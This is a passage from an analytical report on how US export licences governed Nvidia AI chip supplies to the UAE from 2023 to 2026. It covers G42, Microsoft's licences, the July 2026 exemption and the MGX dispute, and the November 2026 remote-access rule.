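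CSIS took a middle position. It was willing to see the United States support projects led by Microsoft but was wary of endorsing the UAE's larger ambitions. A G42 executive suggested a different compromise, in which the United States would keep each new generation of chips to itself for perhaps six months before exporting it. This would protect the American lead for a while but would not restrict who used the chips after they arrived.

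FDD responded to the missile report by urging the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licences. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls for the less drastic step of independent checks on G42's operations, ownership and partnerships, because the company's assurances are not enough.

In February 2026 G42 announced its own "Assurance Compute Framework" for securing American chips, as part of a State Department programme. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that this lets a company that wants to buy the chips help write the rules for buying them. Their report is partisan and mostly about the Trump family's business dealings with Sheikh Tahnoon, but they are right to be uneasy on this point, because most of the public evidence that G42 has addressed Washington's concerns about China comes from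 G42 itself and from Microsoft, its investor.

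## How US export licences governed the supply, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, Nvidia's best chips needed a US export licence to go to the UAE, so the United States could decide order by order and never had to make a single decision to supply the country or cut it off. Officials can approve or refuse licences, so how strict the requirement is depends on them, though press reports have often treated it as a ban.

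### How a licence works

The exporter usually applies for the licence, rather than the Emirati buyer. The exporter might be Nvidia, a server maker such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, or Microsoft when it equips its own data centre abroad. The application goes to the Commerce Department's BIS and identifies the product, the organisation that will receive it and the end users. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice that later loosened the rules, BIS estimates that filing takes 29.7 minutes. The wait comes afterwards, while Commerce and other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy, consider who the buyer is, how it plans to use the chips and how likely they are to end up in China.

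Officials can approve the application, refuse it or return it without a decision. They can also attach conditions to an approval, such as the inspections that CSIS lists for G42.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a chip may need a regular licence, qualify for an exception or fall outside the controls. The main test is a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more need a regular licence. The A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the threshold, and the H100 scores about 15,800. An Emirati buyer would therefore have needed a regular licence even for the older A100.

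BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. TII therefore needed no licence to rent 4,096 A100s from Amazon, but once the controls covered the UAE, an exporter needed one to send the same chips to Abu Dhabi.

### The 2023 controls

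Nvidia disclosed the first licence requirement for the Middle East in a filing on 28 August 2023. During the quarter that ended on 30 July, the US government had told the company of "an additional licensing requirement for a subset of A100 and H100 products", quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. The requirement covered certain customers and some countries in the Middle East, none of which Nvidia named. It was therefore in place at least two weeks before the Financial Times reported the UAE's purchases, but the public learned of it two weeks after that report. The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement by writing to one company, without publishing a rule.

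Al-Monitor described the chips as being on a "no-export" list, but the passage it quoted from the filing mentions only licensing. The Commerce Department responded on 31 August that the White House "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". This is consistent with the filing, since Nvidia could need a licence without having been refused one. The department's statement doesn't show whether it was approving applications quickly, slowly or hardly at all.

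The UAE's position became clear in October 2023, when BIS announced a rule that extended licence requirements to more than 40 countries. The rule used BIS's lettered country groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 reflects concerns about national security and D:4 concerns about missile technology. The UAE was in D:4, and Nvidia (2023) named it, along with Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, as an affected destination in a filing on 17 October.

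In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had included these countries because of the risk of diversion to China and Macau. But it treated their buyers much more leniently than Chinese ones. Applications to supply an Emirati company would get a "presumption of approval", meaning officials would start out inclined to agree. If the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, they would start out inclined to refuse, even if the chips were going to Abu Dhabi.

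Despite the presumption of approval, Nvidia warned investors that it had "no assurance" of getting licences or a timely answer, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on the A100, H100 and several other chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). In November, Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia was working with customers in the affected regions to get permission to ship.

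It is unknown whether the UAE's 2023 chips arrived before the licence requirements took effect. Any that Nvidia shipped before the US government notified it that summer needed no licence. If the summer requirement didn't cover the UAE or the particular buyer, shipments could have continued without a licence until 23 October, ten weeks after the Financial Times's story. Otherwise, the remaining chips had to wait for approval. Given the queues for H100s at the time, a large order placed that summer would probably have missed the October cut-off. A100s were more likely to ship in time, and the A100 machine at TII that TOP500 dates to 2023 may be an example.

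### Microsoft, G42 and the first approvals

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the Emirati company's board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with both governments, that committed them to rules on security and responsible use. Chips for the partnership still needed an export licence. The agreement was valuable to Washington because an American company with a great deal to lose now had its own obligations if something went wrong.

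Two accounts of what the US government approved next seem to disagree. In September 2024, Semafor reported on H100s that G42 itself was deploying, whereas in January 2025 CSIS described licences for a site that Microsoft operates. Axios had reported in December 2024 that one such licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under US arms embargoes.

These were most likely separate approvals. A licence covers a particular recipient and particular users, so permission for G42's H100s would not have covered a Microsoft data centre, or vice versa. TOP500 dates an H100 machine at Core42 to 2024, which is consistent with this. Semafor may also have described some chips as G42's when they were going into buildings G42 had constructed for Microsoft. The difference matters because G42 is a customer or landlord in a data centre that Microsoft runs, and does not control the chips.

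Meanwhile, BIS was trying to replace some of this case-by-case licensing. From October 2024, a data centre could meet BIS's security requirements once and then receive chips under a general authorisation, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and turned to deals with individual governments.

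### Permissions, plans and deliveries

The numbers grew quickly after that, but they measure different things. A plan between governments doesn't authorise any shipments, and a company may take months to use a licence.

| Date | For whom | Quantity | Status | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | G42 | "Sizable" order of H100s | Approved; deployment beginning in September | Unknown |
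| May 2025 | UAE as a whole | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Plan | Depends on the model |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents | Licensed | 19,100 |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents | Already in the country | 6,800 |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Approved | 88,000 |
| May 2026 | Buyers under the later approvals | First shipments | Deliveries confirmed | Unknown |

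Microsoft announced both of its figures in November 2025. An A100-equivalent is the computing power of one A100, and the 21,500 were really a mixture of A100s, H100s and the newer H200s. To convert them, take the peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, 312 teraflops for an A100 and about 989 for an H100. The answer is 21,500 × 312 ÷ 989, or roughly 6,800 H100s. (The rounder ratio of three to one gives about 7,200.)

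That could fairly be called "thousands", and it is more than twice the 3,000 H100s that Saudi Arabia's Kaust was reportedly buying in 2023. But the chips belonged to Microsoft, which had accumulated them under its own licences, and Emirati customers could only rent time on them, so the figure should not be treated as the missing total for the UAE's purchases.

The September licence added 60,400 A100 equivalents to the earlier 21,500, to be supplied as GB300s, a much newer Nvidia product. Each GPU in a GB300 peaks at about 2,500 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, about eight times the peak of an A100, so the licence was for perhaps 7,500 physical GPUs.

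G42's approval was larger still, at 35,000 GB300s. If the Commerce Department counted each GPU as one GB300, they equal about 280,000 A100s. TII took months to train Falcon-180B; these chips could repeat that training in about a day at half their peak speed. Commerce made the approval conditional on security and reporting requirements. It was the first large, public authorisation for an Emirati company to own such chips, and came more than two years after the Financial Times's story.

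Even so, 35,000 chips was only 7 per cent of the 500,000 a year in the plan that the two governments had announced in May 2025. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE, so Emiratis could use most of the planned supply but would not own it. The confirmation in May 2026 establishes that chips had begun to arrive, but a first shipment may be only a few racks of servers, so it is not evidence that the approved totals were in place.

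### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to G42, Core42 and a list of other organisations. It did so by moving the UAE out of D:4 and into A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment. Since May 2025 BIS had been enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in the D groups and for companies with Chinese parents. The move alone would therefore have freed nearly every buyer in the UAE. To prevent this, BIS kept a licence requirement specifically for the country and exempted the following, according to the Federal Register:

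- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exporter still needs a licence unless everyone who will receive or use the chips is on the list. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or recipients of government grants. The notice does not name TII, and it is unclear whether a research institute of one emirate counts as an agency of the UAE. Exports to TII could therefore still need licences for chips that G42 can import without them.

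The rule mainly widens conditional exceptions to licensing, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). The law firm objected to press coverage that described military goods, satellites and computing hardware alike as licence-free. The notice does, however, use the term "licence-free" for AI chips sent to the listed organisations. G42 and Core42 received only this chip exemption. The American companies and government agencies can also use the wider exception, which covers some military and satellite equipment. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* adds that the change removed restrictions affecting the UAE's drone programmes.

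The department's reasons mostly concerned Iran, trade and investment. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE was also America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. As safeguards against diversion, the department pointed to the UAE's own export controls and the American export-control officer stationed there. It did not assess whether G42 had really broken with China, the question that had held up chips for the company since 2023.

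Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary does not have to consult the Defense Department, which takes part in ordinary licence reviews.

### The dispute over MGX

Much of the argument over the notice came from BIS's statement that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep a steady value). World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, issues USD1.

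Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The Binance investment does not prove that MGX received a favour in return. MGX also did not get G42's exemption, so its exporters still have to apply for licences. But Warren's request for testimony seems reasonable, because the notice does not explain why this one investor was promised favourable treatment. The department also issued the rule without public comment, so nobody could ask for an explanation beforehand.

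Core42 took the opposite view of the rule as a whole. The company maintained that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, and its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, responded to commentary he considered "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The company's view has some merit, because a short list steers chips towards organisations that American officials already know and rewards companies for staying on good terms with them. But officials reviewing individual licences could set conditions for each shipment and hold back the next one if G42 broke them. G42's entry on the list contains no security conditions, although some may survive in earlier licences or separate agreements.

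The exemption for G42 and Core42 is also temporary, expiring on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the notice, the two will have to apply to keep their status if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. It is not obvious how a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon would do so. Days after the rule came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). That could be a step in this direction, but selling a minority stake would not by itself make G42 American.

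### Remote access from November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access narrowed the gap between the controls on buying chips and those on renting them. It also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The UAE, which needed licences in 2023 because of the same risk, is not one of the five.

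The new rule still applies to G42. Under the July notice, a place on the exempt list does not override restrictions in part 744 of the export regulations, which cover who buyers are and how they use a product. BIS put the remote-access control in that part. By that wording, G42 can import chips without a licence for its own work or for Emirati customers, but not if the exporter knows that Chinese-owned companies will rent a "significant" amount of the computing power. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what a social media user sees next.

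"Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, whether in one data centre or several linked ones, as Morrison Foerster explains. Dividing that by each chip's score gives about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. The 4,096 A100s that TII rented for Falcon-180B would be well over the limit, while the 384 it used for Falcon-40B would be far below it. The limit applies to computing power at any one time, so a company can partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A Chinese company renting 750 H100s in Abu Dhabi would stay under the limit and, at the efficiency assumed earlier, could train a model like Falcon-180B in about four months.
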